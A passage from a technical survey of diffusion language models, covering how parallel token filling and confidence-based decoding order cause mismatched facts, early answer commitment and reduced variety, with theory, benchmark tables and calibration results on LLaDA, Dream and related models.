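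Always choosing the most probable word for each blank doesn't prevent mismatched words and can make them more common. Suppose a model is filling in a laureate's birth year and city, and gives 40% probability to Albert Einstein (1879, Ulm) and 30% each to Henri Becquerel (1852, Paris) and Pierre Curie (1859, Paris). The most probable year is 1879, at 40%, and the most probable city is Paris, at 60%. A sampler that fills both blanks at once with the most probable words will write "born in 1879 in Paris" every time, which is wrong for all three laureates.

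The standard measure of the damage is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It averages, over correct texts, the logarithm of how much more probable each text should be than the sampler makes it. In the two-case example, each true sentence should have a probability of 0.5 and gets 0.25:

KL = Σ p(year, city) · log₂ [ p(year, city) / (p(year) · p(city)) ] = 2 × 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1 bit

This sum also defines the mutual information between the two blanks, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other. Here, knowing the year determines which of two equally likely cities fills the other blank, so the mutual information is exactly one bit.

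More training wouldn't recover that bit. The loss for masked diffusion penalises each position separately, so the model in the example already has the lowest possible loss. *A Convergence Theory for Diffusion Language Models* (Li and Cai, 2025) splits the upper bound on a sampler's error into two parts. The first depends on how much information each token carries about the others, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/T if the sampler fills random positions in T passes of similar size. The second is the model's training error, which doesn't depend on the number of passes.

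### From two blanks to many

For more than two blanks, the loss is the total correlation:

C = Σ H(Xᵢ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ)

H(Xᵢ) is the entropy of blank i, given the text so far, and H(X₁, …, Xₙ) is the joint entropy of all the blanks. In the example, each blank has one bit of entropy and the pair also has one bit, so C = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. *ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to a run with several passes. The smallest possible KL divergence is then the sum of the total correlations of the groups filled in each pass, averaged over the texts that could precede them. This sum is zero if each pass fills only one token.

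The measure limits how often the sampler can produce impossible outputs. If it equals C bits, at least a fraction 2^(−C) of the sampler's outputs must be combinations that the correct distribution allows. For one bit, that is at least half.

Suppose the sentence about the laureate has four blanks, for the name, birth year, birth city and year of the prize. With the same two people, C = 4 − 1 = 3 bits, and only one in eight sentences from a single pass is consistent. But a sampler that fills the name first can then fill the other three together without error. Total correlation therefore overstates how many passes a text needs when a few words determine the rest. Dual total correlation handles this case better. It is the entropy of the whole text minus the total uncertainty that remains when each token is predicted from all the others. In this example it is one bit, however many further details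 the sentence includes.

The error also depends on the prompt. If the question names Einstein, the model has no other candidate to confuse him with, and the sampler can fill every blank at once. The risk is greatest when the model gives several candidates similar probabilities, which is also when models of any kind tend to hallucinate.

### What a confidence threshold guarantees

The common defence is to fill only the blanks where the model is confident. Wu and colleagues fill every blank whose top word has a probability above a threshold, or the single most confident blank if none qualifies.

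This helps because the probability that at least one token is wrong can't exceed the sum of the tokens' individual error probabilities. If each of n chosen tokens has a probability of at least 1 − e, that sum is at most ne. All n tokens are therefore right together with a probability of at least 1 − ne, however they depend on each other.

| Each token's probability | 2 tokens | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 20 tokens |
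|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 98% | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 80% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

These are worst cases. Ten tokens at 0.95 would all be right 60% of the time if their errors were independent, and 95% of the time if the errors always occurred together. But the worst case can occur, as in one of Kang and colleagues' tasks, which is to copy a list and replace one randomly chosen item with a new one. With 20 items, each position should keep its old item with a probability of 0.95. A threshold of 0.9 accepts all 20 predictions at once, and the sampler returns the list unchanged, which is always wrong. At LLaDA2.0's threshold of 0.95, a full block of 32 tokens accepted at once could likewise always contain an error, though a pass rarely needs to accept a whole block.

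*Fast-dLLM++* (Kasa, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a related guarantee from Wu and colleagues. If (n + 1)e is below 1, the top words for the n blanks also form the most probable combination. When the model's confidence in each word is 0.95 (e = 0.05), this covers up to 18 tokens. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the most probable of many combinations could still be right only 10% of the time.

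Kasa and colleagues relax the rule by using every token's probability instead of only the lowest. Nine tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.90 fail the original test, since 11 × 0.10 is more than 1. The new rule accepts them because the probability that all ten are right is at least 81%, while any other combination has a probability of at most 10%. On mathematics and coding tests with LLaDA-8B, the new rule raised speed by up to 37% at comparable accuracy. Both rules depend on the model's probabilities being reliable. If predictions at 0.99 are right only 90% of the time, the third row of the table applies instead of the first.

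### How many passes are enough in theory?

The answer depends on whether error is measured per token or over the whole text. *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model* (Feng, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares both. Token-level error is perplexity, which reflects how well the model predicts words on average. Sequence error is the probability that the model generates a text the language doesn't allow, so a single bad token makes the whole text wrong. If each token were independently right 99% of the time, a 100-token text would be free of errors only 37% of the time.

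For token-level error, they prove that the number of passes needn't grow with the length of the text. The proof covers n-gram languages, in which each word depends only on the few before it, and assumes that the model has learned the language with little error. For sequence error, they construct a language with a vocabulary of 16 symbols in which hidden states generate the words. If the number of passes is only a certain fixed fraction of the text's length, the sampler gets more than half its texts in this language wrong, even with a well-trained model. This result doesn't establish that the same is true of English.

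Their experiments support this. A small diffusion model matched the perplexity of GPT-2 Medium, an early autoregressive model, using 32 passes for 1,024 tokens. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, the accuracy of a diffusion model with 1.1 billion parameters fell sharply once it used fewer passes than the text had tokens. A test of fluency such as perplexity can therefore miss the problem entirely. The error in "Born in 1879 in Warsaw" adds one bit to the sentence's log loss, which barely changes its perplexity when spread over a dozen tokens.

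Chen, Cong and Li (2025), in *Optimal inference schedules for masked diffusion models*, prove more general limits for samplers that fill random positions. The number of passes needed grows with the total correlation or the dual total correlation, whichever is smaller, and only logarithmically with length. To choose a schedule with this few passes, the sampler needs an estimate of one of these quantities. They also prove that no sampler can find a fast schedule for every kind of text without knowing something about the text in advance. In their hardest case, the tokens look independent until the sampler has filled a certain number of them, after which all the others are determined.

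Confidence-based rules respond to each text as they go, which makes them harder to analyse. Cai and Li (2026), in *Confidence-Based Decoding is Provably Efficient for Diffusion Language Models*, study a rule that goes through the blanks in random order and stops each pass when the summed entropy of the filled tokens exceeds a limit. This works because the total correlation of a group can't exceed the summed entropy of all but one of its tokens. DiffusionGemma's entropy budget has a similar logic. Cai and Li assume that the model predicts each blank perfectly. For a text of L tokens with entropy H, they prove that the average number of passes needed to keep the KL divergence below ε is at most

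4 · (H/ε + 1) · (log₂ L + 1) + 1

Predictable text therefore needs few passes even if it is long. But the guarantee is loose at ordinary lengths. With L = 1,024, H = 50 and ε = 1, it allows 2,245 passes, more than twice as many as filling one token at a time. Cai and Li's second rule, which stops when any single token's entropy is too high, has a limit of 2√(HL/ε) + 1, or about 454 passes for the same numbers. They consider this the weaker result because the limit grows faster with length and the sampler has to know H beforehand.

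Thresholds can also slow generation. *From Bits to Rounds* (2025) derives a minimum number of passes for threshold-based sampling and concludes that it becomes sequential when entropy is high. In the laureate example, no year or city has a probability above 50%, so a sampler with a threshold of 0.9 avoids the false sentences but fills only one blank in the first pass, losing the speed of choosing several words at once.

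### Do other kinds of diffusion need fewer passes?

Uniform-state models such as DiffusionGemma can revise a word after choosing it. Many researchers have assumed that this makes them better suited to filling many positions at once. There is some theoretical support for that conclusion, but for a reason other than revision.

Earlier work found that a standard sampler for uniform-state diffusion needs a number of passes proportional to the length of the text. *Provably adaptive sampling with uniform and remasking discrete diffusion models* (2026) attributes this to the sampler. With a better sampler, the number of passes depends mainly on the dual total correlation for both uniform-state models and masked models that can remask, as it does for ordinary masked diffusion.

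Chen and Wang (2026), in *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models*, proved that diffusion methods can also differ in how many passes they need. Their "language" is a large random collection of d-bit strings, and the task is to draw one. Uniform-state diffusion and Gaussian diffusion, which adds numerical noise, both need about √d passes (ignoring logarithmic factors), while masked diffusion can need about d. For strings of 10,000 bits, masked diffusion can therefore need thousands of passes where the other two need hundreds.

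Chen and Wang attribute the gap to a "critical window", the range of noise levels in which the partly corrupted text begins to show which string it came from. Above this range the original string is almost impossible to identify, and below it the string is obvious. For masked diffusion, the window's share of the noise range shrinks roughly as 1/d, compared with 1/√d for the other two, so a sampler needs more attempts to find it. They stress that the inability to change a chosen token does not cause the gap.

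This doesn't show that DiffusionGemma mixes up fewer facts than LLaDA. Random strings lack the structure of language, and the result for masked diffusion assumes that the model's small errors fall where they do the most harm.

### Measured losses

Kang and colleagues built ParallelBench to measure these errors. Ten of its 17 tasks involve operations on a queue of customers, such as reversing or shuffling it. The researchers chose tasks that differ in total correlation, which measures how much the output tokens depend on one another. Copying and reversing have zero total correlation, because the prompt determines every token. Shuffling has high total correlation, because a customer placed in one position can't appear in another.

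For simple lists with one token per item, they work out how often a perfect model would succeed. With six items:

| Tokens per pass | Copy | Replace a random item | Shuffle | Bits lost when shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 31% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 12% | 3.0 |
| 6 | 100% | 0% | 1.5% | 6.0 |

The replacement column assumes that the sampler always takes the most probable word. Kang and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaDA 1.5, a later version of LLaDA-8B, on the list tasks, and its accuracy followed the formulas.

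The customer queues showed the same pattern with three to six names. At one token per pass, LLaDA 1.5 was nearly perfect at shuffling and at replacing a random customer, but it got less than half right when the prompt specified which position to replace. As the number of tokens per pass rose, accuracy fell to zero on shuffling and dropped quickly on random replacement, but stayed about the same on replacement at a given position. Fine-tuning on the queues brought accuracy on all three tasks close to 100% at one token per pass. With more tokens per pass, replacement at a given position remained accurate, while the other two tasks still declined. This is strong evidence that the independence error is real and separate from a lack of ability.

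Some of the mistakes are the kind that the laureate example predicts. When asked to shuffle a queue of three customers, Jack Burns, Jessica Martin and Tyler Lopez, LLaDA 1.5 returned Jack Burns with "Jessica Lopez" and "Tyler Martin", two people who weren't in the queue. Other mistakes are easier to spot, such as "drinks drinks" in a summary and "an disrespectful student" in a paraphrase, so only the invented customers count as hallucinations in the usual sense.

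Kang and colleagues also compared models on longer queues of 15 people and on other tasks. LLaDA and Dream filled two tokens per pass, but Mercury's setting isn't public. The two models on the right are autoregressive.

| Task (% correct) | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B | Mercury | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the queue | 97 | 91 | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| Shuffle the queue | 21 | 87 | 92 | 85 | 96 |
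| Write a 4×4 Latin square | 36 | 35 | 59 | 88 | 24 |
| Write a grammatical sentence from four unrelated words | 73 | 56 | 99 | 98 | 99 |

LLaDA's fall from 97% to 21% fits the theory, since any new order counts as a shuffle but only one counts as a reversal. Dream, however, shuffles about as well as Qwen even at two tokens per pass. A name takes several tokens and comes with quotation marks and commas, so a sampler can often pair tokens that don't conflict. Errors therefore depend on which tokens share a pass as well as on how many. The results for Latin squares, grids in which each symbol appears once in every row and column, are harder to interpret, because LLaMA did worse than all three diffusion models even though it writes one token at a time. The comparison is clearer for grammar, where LLaDA 1.5 was nearly perfect at one token per pass and scored 72% at two.

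A confidence threshold did better than a fixed number of tokens per pass, but no single threshold suited every task. When Kang and colleagues picked the best threshold for each question after the fact, the model was more accurate and much faster. Asking for written reasoning before the answer also reduced the losses, because the reasoning settles choices that the model would otherwise have to make all at once in the answer. However, the reasoning took eight times as many tokens, which cancels much of the gain in speed.

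These errors barely lower scores on common benchmarks. LLaDA 1.5 lost only a little accuracy on GSM8K and two similar tests as it generated more tokens per pass. Wu and colleagues combined their threshold with a method for reusing earlier computation and reported speed-ups of up to 27.6 times with minimal loss of accuracy. They measured accuracy on mathematics and coding tests, so their results don't rule out larger losses in open-ended writing, where many continuations are acceptable.

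Autoregressive models can also make this error when they choose several tokens at once. Medusa is an add-on that lets an autoregressive model guess several tokens ahead and then check the guesses. When Kang and colleagues removed the check and forced the model to accept two tokens per step, quality dropped significantly, even for copying. The error gets through when nothing checks that the tokens fit together, as in a basic masked diffusion model. Yao (2026) points out in *Remask, Don't Replace* that the mismatched tokens then become context for later predictions unless the sampler can reopen them.

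### Errors that remain at one token per pass

If a sampler fills one token per pass, the total correlation of every group is zero and this mechanism can't cause errors. LLaDA and Dream filled one token per pass on Guo and Tan's short questions, so the mechanism can't explain why they had higher hallucination rates there than their autoregressive partners.

ParallelBench doesn't check claims about the world. Guo and Tan's experiment on long answers comes closest to testing the mechanism on real facts. Extra passes helped Dream but not LLaDA, so most of LLaDA's false claims probably have another source, such as gaps in what it learned. If a model wrongly gives Warsaw a probability of 90% after "1879", filling the blanks one at a time will still reproduce the mistake.

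Parallel filling can also reduce accuracy where total correlation is zero. When Kang and colleagues lengthened the queues to more than 20 people, LLaDA 1.5 became much worse even at copying them as the number of tokens per pass rose. A perfect model would still copy them correctly, but imperfect models seem to need the tokens already written to keep their place in the list.

A sampler can fill several tokens in one pass even when it has more passes than tokens. Feng and colleagues' models used 2,048 passes for texts of up to 512 tokens and still produced more invalid texts than autoregressive ones. Their sampler fills each position at a random time. If these times are spread evenly, about 64 pairs of tokens in a 512-token text will share a pass, so the remaining gap could come from the independence error, imperfect learning or both. Guo and Tan's samplers filled exactly one token at a time,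 so their errors could come only from what the model had learned and the order in which it filled the blanks.

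## When does a diffusion model settle on its answer?

An autoregressive model settles on each word when it writes it. A diffusion model produces a guess for every blank on every pass, so three different events could count as settling:

- The model's best guess for a position stops changing.
- The sampler commits a token to that position.
- The network's internal activations contain enough information for a separate program to predict the answer, or to predict whether it will be right.

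In the Danube example, "Black" could have been the model's best guess for its position from the first pass, but new context could have changed that guess until the sampler committed it in the fourth pass.

Committing the most confident predictions first works well when easy words help the model predict hard ones, but badly when a word that looks easy depends on words that are still blank.

### How early the right answer appears

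In *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recorded LLaDA-8B's best guesses at every step on GSM8K's arithmetic problems and noted when the correct answer first appeared among those guesses.

| Filling order | Correct answer seen by 25% of steps | By 50% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident first, blocks of 32 tokens | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| The same, with "Answer:" added as a suffix | 59.7% | 75.8% |
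| Random, one block of 256 tokens | 88.5% | 97.2% |

The large gap between the first and last rows doesn't isolate the effect of filling order, because the block size also changes. With blocks of 32, the sampler has filled only the first 128 positions by the halfway point, and the answer to an arithmetic problem usually comes near the end.

The percentages also cover only questions that the model eventually got right, so they leave out any where it settled on a wrong answer from the first pass. They count the first time the right answer appears, even though it could then disappear for a while. The results therefore show that right answers often appear early, but we can't infer from them that an early answer is usually right.

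Li and colleagues used the finding to save time. Their sampler measures the gap between the two highest raw scores at each answer position. Once the average gap is large enough, it fills all the remaining blanks at once. This reduced the number of steps by up to 3.4 times on LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B with little loss of accuracy, so the later steps often don't change anything important.

Later steps sometimes make the answer worse. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) found in *Time Is a Feature* that LLaDA-8B's final answer was right on 68.5% of GSM8K problems, but that the right answer appeared at some step on 80.5%. The model therefore had the right answer at some step on about 38% of the problems it finally got wrong. In one case the answer was 25 at step 55 and 2 at step 64, the last step. Since LLaDA can't change filled positions, at least part of the lost answer must have been a guess for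 a position that was still blank.

The 12-point gap probably overstates how much the model loses. The model had 64 chances to show the right answer, and one that switches between several numbers will sometimes land on the right one by chance. Wang and colleagues took a vote over all the steps, giving later steps more weight, but this raised accuracy by only 1.5% on average across their tests, so most of the gap can't be recovered without already knowing the answer.

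Diffusion models settle on some kinds of words sooner than others. In *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, Lu (2026) masked 40% of the tokens in short Wikipedia passages and had LLaDA-8B restore them in 32 steps. The model's best guess for a number stopped changing after 3.4 steps on average, compared with 4.1 for nouns and about 5 for punctuation and function words such as "of". Guesses that settled earlier were not always more accurate. In one run, guesses that never changed were right 62% of the time, compared with 31% for those that settled between steps 5 and 9 and 49% for those that settled later. Most of each passage was visible from the beginning, so the timings would differ for a model generating text from scratch.

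### What the internal activations show

There is less evidence on internal activations. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied six diffusion models that write code. For each model, they averaged the activations over programs that passed their tests and over programs that failed, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. When they scored new programs along that direction, a passing attempt scored higher than a failing attempt at the same problem 67% to 81% of the time.

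For one of the models, DiffuCoder-7B, Miglani and colleagues compared the activations with a simple score based on the entropy of the output probabilities. The activations reached an AUROC of 0.842 and the entropy score 0.838, a negligible difference on just 19 problems. The researchers took DiffuCoder's activations from the last step, so the comparison can't show when the information became available, a question they leave for later work.

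Lu took measurements at every step, but for single words rather than whole answers. A simple classifier could identify a masked word's part of speech 57.9% of the time at the first step and 60.2% at the last. Its accuracy for the exact word rose from 13.4% to 15.5%, though a third of the test words never appeared in its training data, which lowers these two figures. Almost all the information the classifier could use was present at the first step, and part of speech was much easier to identify than the exact word.

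### Snowballing

An autoregressive model commits to its text in order, so a false claim can affect only what comes after it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions that the models often answered wrongly and then justified with at least one false claim. In a separate test, ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 could identify 87%. Most of the false claims therefore arose because the explanation had to support a wrong answer the model had already written, not because the model lacked the knowledge.

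*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) measures how far one unsupported claim leads to another in long answers:

RR = P(next claim unsupported | this one unsupported) / P(next claim unsupported | this one supported)

A ratio of 1 would mean no snowballing, with unsupported claims equally likely after supported and unsupported ones. The ratio rose from 1.28 to 2.85 as the models got larger. Some of this reflects the topic, because a model that knows nothing about a subject will make one unsupported claim after another. Counting only answers that contain both supported and unsupported claims lowers the ratios to between 1.08 and 1.71, still above 1. A higher ratio doesn't mean that larger models state more falsehoods, because it also rises when errors after a supported claim become rarer.

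In a diffusion model, an early error can spread to the text before and after it. *Targeted Remasking* (Yao, 2026) gives an example from LLaDA2.1, which assigns "Eiffel" a probability of 0.97 when the context contains "France", and "Tokyo" 0.91 when it contains "Japan" instead. If the sampler commits the wrong country first, the model will confidently supply the wrong tower, even if the tower comes earlier in the sentence. One error can also keep another in place. In an example from *Dependency-Aware Revocable Decoding for Efficient Diffusion Large Language Model Inference* (2026), the word "football" stayed in a text because of a mistaken "field" nearby, and the context no longer supported it once the sampler removed "field".

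The closest parallel to Zhang and colleagues' finding is that a sampler can commit an answer before the reasoning printed above it. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) call a response "answer-first" if the sampler commits the answer before the median reasoning token. On competition problems from MATH-500, with 512 positions to fill, 73.9% of LLaDA-8B's responses were answer-first. The sampler typically committed the answer 23% of the way through the run and the median reasoning token halfway through. In an answer-first response, the model writes much of the reasoning to fit an answer it can no longer change.

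On GSM8K, the share was lower, at 15.9%. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised it to 24.5% and lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 74.3%. Yeom and colleagues then allowed the sampler to commit only within 16 positions of the leftmost blank. This restriction raised accuracy to 82.5% without the added sentence and 83.2% with it. It corrected 59.5% of the answer-first errors made without the sentence, but only 16.4% of the other errors.

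That pattern suggests that committing early caused many of the errors, though questions that lead to early answers may differ in other ways. Yeom and colleagues also warn against treating an early answer as a blind guess. The network reads the whole question on every pass and may do much of the calculation internally before any reasoning appears.

Yao examined LLaDA2.1's errors on CMATH, a mathematics test, and found that in 79.9% of them the reasoning was correct but the final answer was corrupted. These errors can't come from reasoning being fitted to a wrong answer. LLaDA2.1 writes in blocks of 32 tokens, so most of the reasoning is usually in place before the answer.

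### Long addition in the wrong order

Addition makes a useful test because it is clear which digits depend on which. Consider these two sums:

5368 + 1635 = 7003

5364 + 1635 = 6999

The inputs differ only in the last digit of the first number, but every digit of the result changes. In the first sum, 8 + 5 sends a carry to the left. The next two columns each add up to 9, so they pass the carry on, and the leading digit becomes 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. The second sum has no carry, so its leading digit is 6.

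Long carry chains are rare. With random digits, a column adds up to 9 one time in ten, so the chance of three in a row is one in a thousand. A model can therefore do well on ordinary sums by looking only a few columns to the right, and it will be just as confident when the carry starts further away. In *The Confidence Shortcut*, Kim and No (2026) tested whether this happens.

They trained very small masked diffusion models on 20,000 sums of 32-digit numbers, using three methods. Standard training hides digits at random. PUMA trains on the partly filled answers that a confidence-based sampler would produce, but with the correct digits filled in. PAPL keeps the random masks but gives more weight to blanks where the model already gives the right digit a high probability. Each model then filled in one digit per step, either in order of confidence or from the least significant digit to the most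 significant.

| Columns in the carry chain | Standard: confidence / lowest first | PUMA: confidence / lowest first | PAPL: confidence / lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sums | 100% / 100% | 99.9% / 100% | 99.9% / 99.9% |
| At least 12 | 99.6% / 100% | 86.4% / 100% | 61.8% / 72.4% |
| At least 28 | 99.2% / 100% | 90.8% / 100% | 2.6% / 3.0% |

The model from standard training could solve every test case, but it failed on a few when it generated digits in confidence order. PUMA and PAPL, which both match training to confidence order, made the model much worse at long chains but hardly affected ordinary sums. PUMA's model could still add perfectly if it started from the lowest digit, but PAPL's could not, so a better order at generation time doesn't always fix the errors that training introduces.

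The errors occurred at the digit just above the chain, the 7 in the first sum. Kim and No found that the models used the carry out of that column instead of the carry into it. Because 5 + 1 produces no carry, this shortcut adds none and gives 6. PUMA's model committed this digit before any digit in the chain in 32.9% of cases, compared with 0.2% for standard training. All 751 of the PUMA model's early predictions of this digit followed the shortcut. The carry happened to be right in 441 of them, so those digits were correct, and the other 310 were wrong.

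LLaDA-8B has the same weakness. On 200 sums with chains of 28 columns, it got 8.5% wrong when it filled in digits in order of confidence and none wrong when it started from the lowest digit. Writing left to right is no safer for addition, because an autoregressive model that writes the sum normally has to produce the leading digit before it has written any of the digits that determine the carry. A diffusion model can use a better order, but filling in order of confidence doesn't reliably produce it.

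Kim and No's other tests gave mixed results. In mazes with very long corridors, the standard model was right 93% of the time when it filled cells in order of confidence and 100% when it filled them by eliminating dead ends. In nested calculations, solving the inner operations first made little difference. For sudoku, PUMA raised accuracy on blank cells from 62.9% to 75.3%. Confidence is a better guide in sudoku because a cell with only one possible digit is the right one to fill next.

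All these tests filled one position per step, so they avoided the independence error that comes from choosing several words at once. Filling several positions per step also creates another difficulty, which *Beyond Surface Reasoning* (2025) calls the parallel–sequential contradiction. Later stages of reasoning depend on the results of earlier ones, but parallel filling writes words from different stages at the same time. To fill all 33 digits of a long sum in one pass, the network would have to work out every carry internally, without any written digits to help.

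### Better single answers, less variety

Committing the most confident token first usually improves a single answer but makes repeated answers more alike. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, compared several rules for choosing which token to commit next, using LLaDA-8B and committing one token per step. The table shows how often one attempt was right and how often at least one of 16 was. HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

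| Rule for choosing the next position | MATH500: 1 attempt | 16 attempts | HumanEval: 1 attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token probability | 34.9% | 46.5% | 41.0% | 57.3% |
| Lowest entropy | 29.4% | 60.6% | 38.7% | 67.0% |
| Random | 25.1% | 63.0% | 19.6% | 54.9% |
| Fang and colleagues' lookahead method | 36.0% | 70.0% | 38.5% | 69.5% |

On mathematics, filling in tokens in random order gives much worse results with one attempt but much better results with 16. On code, it gives worse results in both cases. The lookahead method, which checks how promising the rest of the text would be after each candidate token, largely avoids the trade-off between single and repeated attempts.

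Fang and colleagues explain the loss of variety with an upper limit on entropy. If a sampler commits a token only when the model's top prediction has a probability of at least 1 − δ, the entropy of a text of L tokens from a vocabulary of V is at most

H ≤ L · [ −δ ln δ − (1 − δ) ln(1 − δ) + δ ln(V − 1) ]

With δ = 0.05 and a vocabulary of 50,000, the part in brackets is 0.74, equivalent to choosing between about two equally likely tokens at each position.

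The limit is correct but a weak explanation. Two choices per token still allow about 10³⁰ different texts of 100 tokens, far more than 16 varied attempts require. The limit also holds only with a fixed threshold, but the samplers in the experiment committed one token per step, however low its probability.

The large gap between the first rule in the table and the entropy rule over 16 attempts may be partly due to when each one draws tokens. The first rule draws a token for every blank and then keeps the draw with the highest probability, which discards most unusual draws. The entropy rule chooses the position before drawing a token, so an unusual token can be kept.

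In *The Flexibility Trap*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose another cause. They found that when LLaDA fills in tokens in order of confidence, it tends to postpone words such as "Therefore" and "Since", which often determine where an argument goes next. By the time the sampler returns to them, the text that follows is already written and only one connecting word fits. In left-to-right order, the same model has to choose the word while several continuations are still possible.

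In tests of LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream, confidence order was often as good as left-to-right order or better for a single attempt, but left-to-right order did better as the number of attempts grew. With 1,024 attempts per problem on HumanEval, LLaDA solved 21.3% of the problems only in left-to-right order and 0.6% only in confidence order. Larger blocks, which give the sampler more freedom to choose positions, also steadily reduced variety.

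If the sampler steers the model down the same path each time, repeated answers will agree whether or not they are right. This matters for hallucination because people often treat such agreement as a sign that an answer is true.

### Critical windows

Critical windows, the short parts of a run in which a feature of the output settles, also occur when the output isn't a random string. *Critical windows* (2024) develops the theory for the kind of diffusion models used for images and audio, and *Blink of an eye* (2025) extends it to autoregressive models and to diffusion over discrete tokens.

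A simple case shows why the windows can be so short. Suppose a model has learned two equally likely texts that differ in D positions, and the sampler fills positions in random order. The choice between the texts stays open until the sampler fills one of those D positions. When a fraction t of the text is still masked, the probability that all D are masked is about t^D.

| Positions that differ | Share of text filled when the choice is 10% likely to be settled | When it is 90% likely |
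|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 10 | 1% | 21% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2.3% |

A diffusion model settles on the subject of an essay almost at once, because the subject affects hundreds of words. A mistake about which person a question refers to is therefore likely to happen in the first few steps and shape everything after them. A birth year that appears only once can settle at any point in the run, so a wrong date can also occur at any point. A model that writes left to right chooses between two possible texts at the first word where they differ, wherever that word is.

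In Chen and Wang's simulations with random strings, masked, uniform-state and Gaussian diffusion all reached the window when the corrupted string carried the same amount of information about the original. Masked diffusion had a narrower window and crossed it more abruptly, but this doesn't show that masked models make worse choices inside it.

Real text is harder to study, but one method is to change the sampler partway through generation. Some samplers use guidance, which pushes each prediction towards a requirement in the prompt. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) defines a "commitment horizon" as the earliest point after which switching guidance off reduces success by no more than a small tolerance. The output could already be on course to meet the requirement while much of the text was still masked. The same method might show when a model settles on a false claim, if the requirement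 were that the text be true.

Lu instead remasked 20% of the tokens at a chosen step and let the run continue. Remasking at step 2 lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, almost entirely at positions that Lu hadn't remasked. Remasking around the middle of the run caused the largest drop, about 11 points, but nearly all of it was at the remasked positions. Early tokens thus had more influence on the rest of the text, as expected from the simple case above, although the effect was small.

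### The model or the decoding rule?

The clearest way to separate the effects of a model's weights from those of its decoding rule is to keep the weights and change the rule. LLaDA-8B's addition errors disappeared when it started from the lowest digit, so they came from the decoding rule. The rule also caused it to answer before reasoning on MATH-500, since the share of answer-first responses fell from 73.9% to zero when Yeom and colleagues made it write in blocks of 32 tokens. LLaDA2.0's blocks are also that short. DiffusionGemma's blocks can hold both a short argument and its answer, but the model can revise the answer until it finishes the block.

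When a model settles on its answer also depends on its training and settings, as a comparison of LLaDA and Dream shows. The table gives what share of its reasoning each model committed after its answer on MATH-500, and how much accuracy it gained from keeping commitments near the leftmost blank.

| Positions to fill | LLaDA-8B: reasoning after answer | LLaDA-8B: gain | Dream-7B: reasoning after answer | Dream-7B: gain |
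|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 80% | 9.3 points | 2% | 3.2 points |
| 512 | 77% | 8.1 points | 2% | 2.4 points |
| 1,024 | 2% | 0.4 points | 1% | 5.3 points |

With enough room, LLaDA mostly stopped writing its reasoning after its answer, and the restriction no longer helped. Dream rarely did so at any length, perhaps because it started from an autoregressive model, though the two models also differ in data and other training. (Dream's gain at 1,024 positions comes mostly from 54 responses that ran on until they filled the space, all of them wrong.)

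The format of the answer can override that difference. Yeom and colleagues turned 640 arithmetic problems into multiple-choice questions and reserved one position at the end for the letter of the answer. Dream then committed to the letter within the first 1% of the run, whereas on MATH-500 it committed to its answer 42% of the way through. Forcing the sampler to wait until halfway through the run before filling in the letter raised Dream's accuracy from 55.3% to 69.7% and LLaDA's from 86.7% to 90.0%. Delaying a reasoning token that would have been committed equally early raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on either model. This is the strongest evidence that committing to an answer too early causes errors, at least when the answer has a reserved position.

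The architecture determines which failures are possible. If a left-to-right model generates its answer before its reasoning, the reader can see this because the answer comes first in the text. A masked diffusion sampler can fill in the answer first even when it appears after the reasoning, so the finished text doesn't show the order, and in the basic form of masked diffusion the answer can't then be corrected. The narrower critical windows also result from masking, so changing the filling order won't remove them.

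## Does a diffusion model's confidence match its accuracy?

A masked diffusion sampler usually finalizes the most confident tokens first, so a confident mistake becomes context for the remaining tokens. Yuan and colleagues call this "error locking". It matters more to users whether high confidence means that the finished answer is right.

LLaDA is overconfident on every benchmark tested so far, often by a wide margin. On arithmetic, its confidence can still rank right answers above wrong ones, sometimes better than an autoregressive model's, but on trivia it barely distinguishes them. The result depends heavily on whether researchers record each token's probability when the sampler fixes that token or when they run the model again on the finished answer.

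### Overconfident on arithmetic, but good at ranking

Li, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *The Confidence Paradox*, compared the instruction-tuned LLaDA-8B with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They defined confidence in an answer as the plain average of its tokens' probabilities. LLaDA wrote each answer in 128 steps, and they calculated its confidence from the final pass.

GSM-Hard is GSM8K with larger numbers, SVAMP is a set of short word problems, and TriviaQA asks general-knowledge questions. Each cell gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC.

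| Test | LLaDA-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.9% / 31.2% / 0.826 | 79.8% / 11.7% / 0.611 | 82.2% / 9.0% / 0.737 |
| SVAMP | 86.2% / 10.8% / 0.680 | 83.1% / 10.2% / 0.560 | 84.3% / 7.1% / 0.790 |
| MATH-500 | 15.6% / 73.5% / 0.836 | 46.8% / 49.6% / 0.549 | 56.8% / 33.9% / 0.576 |
| GSM-Hard | 24.8% / 68.2% / 0.690 | 52.4% / 41.9% / 0.671 | 32.1% / 57.8% / 0.691 |
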